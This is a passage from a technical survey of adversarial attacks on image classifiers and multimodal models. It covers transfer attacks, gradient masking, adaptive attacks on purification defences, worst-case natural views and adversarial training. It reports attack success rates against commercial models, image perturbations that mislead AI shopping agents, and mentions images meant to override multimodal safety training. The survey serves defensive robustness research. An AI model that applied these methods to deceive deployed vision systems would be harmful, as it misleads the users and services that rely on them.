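| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, with slopes averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA, another gradient-based method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but cut it by a third to a half on the other networks. The longer search evidently exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50's weights that the other networks don't share. Averaging the slopes over nearby images, and over earlier steps, reduces the effect of those peculiarities and produces changes that fool more networks. ViT, whose design differs most from the surrogate's, was the hardest to fool in every row.

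Losing access to the target therefore reduces the attacker's success rate a lot with a basic method and much less with a better one. A low transfer rate may only mean that the tester used a poor attack.

### Why separately trained networks share errors

Work by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features suggests one reason attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns can mislead all of the networks. Similar arrangements of features in superposition may also contribute. But an attack can succeed without using shared patterns. Nakkiran's modified PGD nearly always fooled its target network but hardly ever fooled a new one.

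In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) measured how much networks have in common. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method of filtering training images to make pictures that contain the features one network uses and few others, then showed these pictures to other networks. The networks' labels agreed more often the stronger their adversarial training was, so ordinary networks seem to rely on partly different features. But on unaltered photographs, the most robust networks agreed with each other less often than ordinary ones did.

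Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask why only some attacks transfer. They distinguish attacks on the data, which change the image, from attacks on the representation, which change the numbers inside a network as it processes the image.

Suppose a network turns an image *x* into a list of H numbers, φ(*x*), and computes its score as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second network stores the same information in a different form, Q⁻¹φ(*x*), where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀ*w*. The two differences cancel, so both networks give every image the same score, and any change to an image changes both scores by the same amount.

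Adding a perturbation δ to the stored numbers instead changes the first network's score by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · Qδ, which are usually different. In the simplest case, both networks store the same two numbers, but in opposite order. The first network takes its score from the first number it stores, and the second network uses the second number. Lowering the first number in each network therefore lowers the first network's score but leaves the second's unchanged.

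If Q is a random rotation and δ is the perturbation that most damages the first network, δ is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and its average effect is zero. The effect on the second network is typically about 1/√H as large as the effect on the first, or about 4% with 512 stored numbers.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. They searched for a single perturbation that would move 20 images of one class into another. Image perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. Inner-layer perturbations worked on the networks used in the search but seldom on others, with occasional exceptions at the first layer, where the networks have had little chance to diverge. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, well above the usual 8/255 (0.03),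 so the experiment provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

The mathematical model explains how two networks can agree on every image and still react differently to the same internal change. It doesn't explain why real networks share errors, because it assumes that both networks compute exactly the same function. Gupta and colleagues use the mathematical model to explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer images designed to override the safety training of models that take both pictures and text. Text designed for that purpose often transfers. In many of these models, a vision network converts the picture into numbers and passes them to a language model, so for the language model, a change to the picture is a change to its internal representation. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues got such images to transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

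### Weaknesses of a whole family of models

Some attacks need neither weights nor queries, and the attacker only has to know what kind of model the target is. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod after they stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture often matches its caption, so recognising written words is useful in training. CLIP also classifies pictures by comparing them with class names, so a name written in the picture can directly influence the label. Recognising words is less useful for a classifier trained only on numbered categories.

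The note is plainly visible and exceeds the usual limits on perturbation size, yet people still see an apple. Defences designed for small perturbations do not address this kind of attack. Learning from captions may have helped such models recognise drawings and sketches, but it also gave attackers a new way to fool them.

Reusing the same vision network in many products creates another shared weakness. Belousov and colleagues point out that a perturbation that fools the network can affect every product that contains it unmodified. If the network's weights are public, an attacker has full access to an important part of each product without access to the product itself.

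### Attacks on commercial multimodal models

The largest recent test of transfer was on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to try to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another, for example by describing an unrelated picture as a market scene. They used three CLIP models as surrogates and never queried the target models while searching for the alterations.

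The target model captioned both the altered photograph and the photograph it was supposed to resemble. A language model then rated how similar the two captions were, and the attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.5. This is stricter than counting errors in that a wrong description of some third scene counts as a failure, but looser in that the captions only have to match in part.

With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Rates for individual models ranged from 62.3% to 85.7%. Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three surrogates. The strongest earlier method used a fourth surrogate and reached 65.5%, about 12 percentage points less than the new attack.

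The 16/255 budget is twice the 8/255 that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. Average attack success on six of the models was 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The altered images also lowered the six models' average score on a set of specific questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that extra reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. The six-point difference is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model easier to fool. A model that reasons about a picture still starts from the output of its vision component.

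The images in the earlier studies, which did not transfer, had to steer the language model's behaviour. This attack changes what the picture appears to show, and it may transfer because vision networks that learned from similar images and captions represent a market scene in similar ways. Nie and colleagues found some support for this when they compared two CLIP surrogates with two open multimodal models. The surrogates' and targets' representations of the same images formed similar patterns, and the similarity was greatest in layers shortly before the last one. Earlier attacks had used only the last layer, while theirs uses several late layers and favours perturbations that work on all the surrogates. Even with a single surrogate, it averaged 60.0% on the six models.

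Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, measured how much an attacker gains by querying the target model. Their method hides parts of a picture from a multimodal model, records how the description changes, and concentrates the perturbation where the model seems easiest to mislead. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they queried the target itself, and up to 93% when they queried only an open model. These are best cases rather than averages, but they suggest that keeping a model's weights private and limiting queries gives little protection.

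These experiments do not cover the newer models that companies have since released. A low success rate on those models might only mean that the attack method was weak. Two methods published in 2025 succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time on the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested, so a tester who relied on either would have concluded that the models were nearly immune.

### Defences that hide the slopes

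Defences have often looked secure because they deprived the attacker of useful slopes without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the developers had chosen.

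"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradients that attackers use to work out how to change an image. The defence may include rounding or other abrupt steps, make random choices, or pass the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

Thermometer encoding, a defence of the first type, shows how such a defence is claimed to work and then fails. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and a seventh 1 appears somewhere above 0.70. The encoding's slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

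The developers therefore designed an attack for encoded images and used it to test their network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The network kept 50% accuracy. After adversarial training with the same attack, it kept 80%, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

In the developers' own tests, images built on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without access to the target network did more damage than one with full access.

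Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to check the label, but treated each jump as a smooth ramp to compute the slopes. These slopes are slightly wrong but still point in a useful direction. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the network without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% for the network with it. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had been trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

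Randomised defences failed in a similar way. One resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the slopes over a sample of those choices, a technique called expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

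Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the two remaining defences, both of which used adversarial training, below the level their developers had claimed. For one of the two, that level was only about 15%, at half the usual perturbation budget.

From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs of trouble:

- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without access does more damage than one with full access.
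- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not do more damage.

The last sign also appeared when Fox and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 Vision and accuracy rose after the budget doubled. Any of these signs shows that a search has failed, but not seeing them doesn't prove that the search succeeded. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, since some defences hide their slopes without showing these signs.

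### Defences tested against the wrong adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks are designed to take the defence into account. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers tested them with such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most ended up no more robust than the undefended network. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth had not replied.

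Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have produced an error. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues kept as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent and concentrated on the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on. Where the gradients were unhelpful, they sometimes used attacks that rely only on the classifier's scores or labels.

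Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail. The result is still striking because independent reviewers had accepted all thirteen and nearly all had passed an adaptive test. No single strategy would have broken every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard package such as AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defence but cannot show that a new kind of defence is strong.

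### Cleaning the image first

Many defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches it. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from 2018, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255, and thought it impractical to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together. Athalye and colleagues did so by computing gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell to 9%.

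Diffusion models revived the idea. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to drown out a faint perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The shortcut that broke PixelDefend works poorly against a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so an attacker can ignore them when computing gradients and still get nearly correct results. A diffusion model changes even clean images considerably, so ignoring it makes the gradients inaccurate.

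AutoAttack also has trouble with this defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons: the slopes vanish or explode over the many cleaning steps, storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, and the added noise makes every run different. *ADBM* (2024) points out that the noise also interferes with how AutoAttack adjusts its step size, because an unlucky draw can look like a lack of progress. Plain PGD with slopes averaged over many draws does better, so tests with AutoAttack alone had made the defence look stronger than it was. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that this form of PGD usually broke more images than AutoAttack, and that the gap widened as the defence added more noise.

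How the attacker computed the slopes mattered even more. In the same paper, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 when the attacker used a memory-saving approximation called the adjoint method. With the same defence and budget, accuracy fell to 46.84% when the attacker computed the slopes directly through a shortened version of the cleaning process.

A later attack, DiffBreak, reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 in tests reported in *TARO* (2026). DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that resemble natural variation within a picture, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. It limits the changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so the 0.0% is not directly comparable with the 46.84%. Talluri reports that the attack also defeated a variant that cleans an image several times and takes a majority vote, and that a second team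 independently confirmed the weakness of diffusion cleaning.

Cleaning can still help against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, the basic ten-step attack on ResNet-50 caused errors on only 8.7% of images when DiffPure protected the target. But GRA, which also used only the surrogate, caused errors on 41.3%.

### Test-time defences from 2025 and 2026

Developers still propose defences that process the image at the time of use, partly because retraining a very large model is expensive. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) re-tested two of the simplest on web shop pages like those an AI agent might read when buying something for a user. Against an attacker who knew the model but not the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker also knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively.

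For more elaborate defences, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Belousov and colleagues protected DINOv2 with dithering, which reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels followed by a blur, the network labelled 90.83% of clean images correctly. Under the strongest attack that ignored the defence, it still labelled 79.55% correctly, compared with 0.39% for the unprotected network. They also report that the defence remained robust against an attacker who knew about the dithering.

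Blurring alone, without dithering, kept 69.72% accuracy under the same attack. Blurring is a smooth operation, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it. Much of the protection against the uninformed attacker may therefore come from the blur, the easier part to get around. Judging the defense requires its accuracy under an attack on the dithering and the blur together, both at 3/255 and at larger budgets.

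*TARO* proposes a diffusion-based defence that, unlike the version of DiffPure in the same tests, kept substantial accuracy under DiffBreak. The test was so slow that it covered only 64 images, repeated three times. With so few images, chance alone can shift the measured accuracy by about 12 percentage points in either direction. *NADD* (2026), which describes another diffusion-based cleaner, used 512 images, which narrows the margin to about four points, and averaged the slopes over 20 random draws. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that small perturbations upset the relations a network finds between patches of an image. Their method adjusts the image to restore those relations, and they report the best results so far on four image collections.

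These evaluations are much better than those of 2018, but they may still overstate robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still describes random, many-step cleaners as hard to test, because computing exact slopes takes so much memory and the results vary from run to run. The fault that Tramèr and colleagues identified also persists. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of cleaning by image compression, describes an improved defence that its developers tested only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, proven guarantees and the ability to work at scale.

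## Searches for the worst natural view of an object

Most of the attacks described so far add computed pixel patterns that no camera would record by chance. Networks may fail because these patterns are unlike anything in ordinary photographs, or because the attacker picks the most damaging of a huge number of possible changes. Researchers can separate these explanations by searching for the worst case among natural changes, such as tilting the picture, moving the camera or changing the lighting.

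The comparison requires measuring the same model's accuracy on unaltered images, after a random change, and after the worst change within the same range. The drop from unaltered to randomly changed images is due to the kind of change, and any further drop under the worst change is due to the search.

### Rotations and shifts

Three numbers describe how an image has been rotated and moved: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. They tested all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the network as wrong on an image if it failed on any of them.

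| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random rotation and shift lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and searching for the worst rotation and shift lowered it by another 32.0. The search accounts for 72% of the total loss on ImageNet, 65% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on MNIST. Choosing the worst case can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without any computed pixel pattern.

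Taking the worst of ten random changes requires no access to the weights, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy about half as much as the full search. Gradient search was much less effective. PGD with 200 steps, applied to the three numbers that define the change instead of to the pixels, left ImageNet accuracy at 63.1%, about the same as a single random change. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak.

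The failures are spread unevenly across the images. If every ImageNet picture had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after a random change, only about 1% would be classified correctly after all ten changes, but 47.8% were. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images were misclassified under only a few combinations of rotation and shift, while a sizeable minority were misclassified under a fifth or more of them.

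Rotating or shifting a picture also cuts off its edges, which might remove part of the object. To test whether this explained the errors, the researchers placed the images on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture, and trained new networks on them. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% after a random change and to 15.4% after the worst one, so missing content was not the cause. But the random change now accounted for nearly half of the total loss, compared with 28% before, so that share depends on the test setup.

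Training against pixel attacks did little to protect networks from rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against small pixel perturbations kept 6.0% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network kept only 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. Combining pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. The two weaknesses therefore seem largely separate, although a search for the worst case exposes both.

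### Unusual poses

Turning a flat picture doesn't show a new side of the object, so *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used three-dimensional computer models of 30 things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of their ordinary views correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then rotated each object at random in all directions and placed it at random positions and distances in front of the camera. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses.

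The often-quoted figure that networks misclassify 97% of the "pose space" comes from random sampling, so it is an average error over an extremely wide range of views and not the result of a search. The range includes buses lying on their roofs and objects far from the camera. Most of the correct classifications were of objects close to the camera. The figure mainly shows how few of the possible poses appear in the photographs that people take and upload.

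In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network labelled correctly, tried 100 random new values for one setting at a time, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, or a sideways move of two pixels. A hundred random angles are on average 3.6 degrees apart, so a finer search might have found even smaller rotations that caused errors.

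Optimisation helped most when the search targeted a particular wrong label. For each object's 50 most common wrong labels, random search typically produced the chosen label in 78% of attempts, while following estimated gradients produced it in 92%.

Nearly all of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence also fooled other classifiers. AlexNet typically misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so its errors here are hardly evidence of a weakness specific to these poses.

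### Errors within the training distribution

A network that has seen few overturned buses may fail on them because its training pictures were not varied enough. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out this explanation by rendering their own training pictures. They made about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, with 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting for each object. Ten numbers set the camera's position, the point it looked at and its upward direction (three each), and its field of view (one). Each scene had one to four lamps, and 11 numbers set each lamp's position, direction, size and colour. All objects had the same plain material and the same background, so the network could not use either to identify the category.

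The researchers drew the test images from exactly the same ranges, so there was no distribution shift. They then searched near each correctly labelled image for an error, using a method called CMA-Search that needs no gradients:

1. Draw several new camera settings from a bell curve centred on the current ones.
2. Render an image for each and record the probability that the network gives to the correct category.
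3. Stop if the network gets any of them wrong.
4. Otherwise, move and reshape the bell curve towards the settings with the lowest probabilities, and repeat for up to 15 rounds.

The same procedure works for the lamps. The table shows how often it found an error and the average change needed, as a percentage of the allowed range. Two of the networks are designed to give the same answer when an object moves sideways in the picture. The two versions of DeiT are transformers, like ViT.

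| Network | Accuracy on ordinary renders | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the light | Average lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
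| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

These errors occur without an unnatural pattern or an unfamiliar kind of view. However, the networks handled ordinary variation poorly, mislabelling between 18% and 42% of random test renders. Madan and colleagues found these errors scattered across all camera and lighting settings, so a correctly labelled image is likely to have a mislabelled one at similar settings. The table fits this explanation, since the three transformers had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest rate of errors from camera movements. The results are therefore weak evidence about classifiers that label nearly all random views correctly.

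The search was also not compared with random steps of the same size. If 1% of the views close to each image cause an error, trying 100 of them at random will find an error for 63% of images. We therefore can't tell from the search rates whether damaging views are rare or common near a typical image. The rates are also imprecise, because each comes from ten batches of only 20 images.

In a test called ViewFool, a vision transformer resisted bad viewpoints better than ResNet-50, so transformers are not necessarily the weaker design. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use 3D rendering, describes this result.

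A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues avoids the problem of low ordinary accuracy. Each input was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Until the training set became very large, networks that labelled more than 99% of new inputs correctly could still be made to fail near almost every input by changing its numbers slightly, without leaving the range of its class. Going from 20 numbers per input to 100 increased the training set needed to prevent this almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers, ten million examples were not enough.

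A rule that checks whether the first number is above 15 never makes a mistake here, so the data doesn't force a classifier to make such errors. Madan and colleagues nonetheless see the result as support for the theorems about data lying near class boundaries. The random starting weights also mattered. One network trained on 100,000 examples with 20 numbers each was robust, and networks trained on fresh data from the same starting weights had errors near only 8% of points, compared with 99% for networks with different random starting weights.

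### Snow and fog

Simulated weather gives the search more freedom than a camera does. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) drew snowflakes at random places in a picture and used gradients to adjust their brightness and direction. The optimised flakes became fainter than the random ones they started from, yet they caused confident errors where heavy random snow had little effect. The researchers also adjusted the parameters that shape simulated fog.

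Kang and colleagues illustrate this contrast with example pictures but don't report accuracy under random snow, so we can't tell how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the snow itself and how much from the search. In their 100-class test, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 94% of clean images correctly. Averaging their reported scores over six strengths gives about 8% under optimised snow and 12% under optimised fog. The snow result is also weaker evidence about natural variation than a rotation result, because a search that can adjust many flakes separately is partly constructing a pixel pattern, even if the image looks like a light snowfall.

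Extra training data was the main source of better accuracy on new photographs in the surveys, but it helped only a little against attack. Kang and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 is the accuracy of networks trained against the attack being tested. Training on about a billion images raised one network's score from 12 to 20 on the snow attack and from 14 to 26 on the fog attack.

### Lighting

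Lighting has received much less attention than shape or surface pattern. Only two of the 28 works that Hull and colleagues reviewed altered the light. Two newer studies tested CLIP models and models that describe pictures or answer questions about them.

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to redraw 300 photographs of everyday objects, each as if lit by three extra lamps. They compared random lamp arrangements with ones chosen by an evolutionary search, which tried up to 4,000 per photograph. The last two columns of the table give the losses in percentage points.

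| Model | Unaltered | Random relighting | Worst relighting found | Loss from relighting | Further loss from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 26 | 25 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 17 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 26 | 16 |

The search accounts for 38% to 64% of the loss, a smaller share than for rotations on ImageNet. These figures are lower limits, because 4,000 tries may miss the worst arrangement.

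Random relighting may lower accuracy partly because the software redraws the whole picture. When GPT-4o rated the images for naturalness on a four-point scale, the originals averaged 3.65. In the test with OpenCLIP, randomly relit images averaged 2.56 and optimised ones 2.11. The search may therefore succeed partly by finding images that the software redrew badly.

For the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5, the score for image descriptions fell from 78.6 to 69.0 under random relighting and to 63.7 under optimised relighting. Random relighting alone thus lowered the score by 9.6 points, and the search lowered it by only another 5.3. The score is GPT-4's rating of how well the descriptions fit, not the share of correct labels. Liu and colleagues ran the search against a CLIP model instead of LLaVA, so a direct search might have lowered the score further.

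On other tasks and models, the drop in score was divided differently between random relighting and the search. Random relighting lowered LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score from 68 to 59, and the search lowered it further to 48, a slightly larger drop. For OpenFlamingo, a smaller model, random relighting lowered the question-answering score from 45 to 40, and the search lowered it to 19.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, reduced accuracy on the same photographs even more with a single coloured triangle of light. Nine numbers set its position, size, shape and colour. After a search over these numbers, accuracy fell to 29% for OpenCLIP, 11% for OpenAI's CLIP and 36% for EVA-CLIP, which had withstood relighting best.

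The study has no results for triangles placed at random, so again the loss can't be fully divided between the search and the triangle itself. But when a simpler measure of success guided the search, OpenCLIP kept 44% accuracy instead of 29%, so at least 15 of the 68 points lost depended on how well the search worked and not on the presence of a triangle. A half-transparent coloured triangle also looks stranger than a change of lighting, so Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to a visible sticker than to natural variation.

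### Training on the worst views

Engstrom and colleagues compared training a network on random changes to images with training it on damaging changes found by search. For the search, they generated ten randomly rotated and shifted versions of each training image at each step and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. The table shows the results on ImageNet.

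| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training with random changes eliminated the accuracy loss from random changes at test time, but it barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Training on the worst of ten cut the accuracy lost to the search from 32.0 to 20.4 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, training with random changes helped much more, raising worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, and training on the worst of ten raised it to 69.2%. A majority vote over several randomly turned copies of each test image raised the best results to 56% on ImageNet and 82% on CIFAR-10.

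Training on optimised weather also helped. For each strength of snow, Kang and colleagues report the best accuracy of any network trained on such snow. It ranged from 84.0% for the faintest snow to 41.2% for the heaviest and averaged about 68%.

Adding damaging examples to the training set only once may not be enough. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors found by their search to 100,000 artificial inputs of 100 numbers each and retrained the network. The search still found an error near every point. They explain that the added examples came from the same ranges as the rest, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger. Engstrom and colleagues chose new examples at every step based on the network's current weaknesses.

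Robustness to new poses may also be limited to the objects used in training. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training set, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how the particular training objects look from different angles, and little of that carried over to other objects of the same class.

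Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, tried to solve this with more objects and more varied viewpoints. They built models of 1,000 objects from 100 classes, using pictures of each taken at many angles, so that they could produce an image from any new position. Because an object often has several separate regions of bad viewpoints, they searched for a mixture of regions instead of a single worst view. Searching for every object in every round of training would have taken too long, so they updated only a random selection each time and shared the bad viewpoints found for one object with others in its class, since these tend to be similar.

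Ruan and colleagues report that networks trained this way became significantly more robust to bad viewpoints, even for objects they had not seen in training. They also adapted randomized smoothing to viewpoints. Their version takes the vote over slightly different camera positions instead of noisy copies of the image, and certifies how far the camera can move without changing the label. Large pretrained models such as CLIP do well on many other unfamiliar images but still performed poorly on the viewpoints the search found.

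## Attempts to close the gap by training and by proof

Engstrom and colleagues made networks more robust to rotation by training them on the worst of ten rotated copies of each image. Training on the worst pixel perturbation follows the same idea and has been the most dependable defence against small changes, including in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. But an attack that nobody has tried yet might still succeed, so other researchers have looked for classifiers whose robustness they can prove.

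### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered every image:

minimum over θ of E( maximum over δ in S of L( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ) )

L is the loss, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over labelled images. The expression resembles the formula for worst-case error, but it uses the loss instead of a count of mistakes because a search can use the gradient of the loss.

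A classifier with two weights shows how this changes what a model learns. Suppose it multiplies a strong feature by 1 and a weak feature by 5, adds the products to get a score, and labels the picture "cat" when the score is positive. In one picture of a cat, the strong feature is 1 and the weak one is 0.1, and an attacker may shift each by 0.2. If the loss is ln(1 + *e*^(−score)), a training step of size 1 divides each feature's value by 1 + *e*^score and adds the result to that feature's weight.

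| Training | Features used | Score | New weight, strong feature | New weight, weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 4.96 |

Ordinary training raises both weights, because both features point to the right answer. The attack reverses the sign of the weak feature, so adversarial training lowers that feature's weight and raises the other weight by more. Over many steps, the classifier stops relying on features that the attacker can reverse.

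In a deep network, nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the procedure behind the best CIFAR-10 networks. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of unaltered images and keep its outputs.
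2. Start from a random perturbation of each image within the budget of 8/255. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255, which is enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other.
3. Compute a loss called TRADES. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered images to five times a measure of how far the outputs for the altered images differ from those for the unaltered ones.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

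The second part of the loss rewards the network for giving the same answer before and after the attack, and the factor of five weights this consistency against accuracy on unaltered images.

An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because of the attack. An ordinary step takes about as much computation as running the network three times, with one forward run and the equivalent of two more to compute the gradients. An adversarial step takes the equivalent of 27 runs. The ten attack steps use 20 of these, one goes to computing outputs for the unaltered images, and six go to the final loss and its gradients.

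Adversarial training can only be as good as the attack it uses, as the failure of thermometer encoding showed. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and others in which TRADES produced gradient masking under some settings, so researchers need to test even this standard method with attacks that don't depend on gradients.

### The best robust accuracies so far

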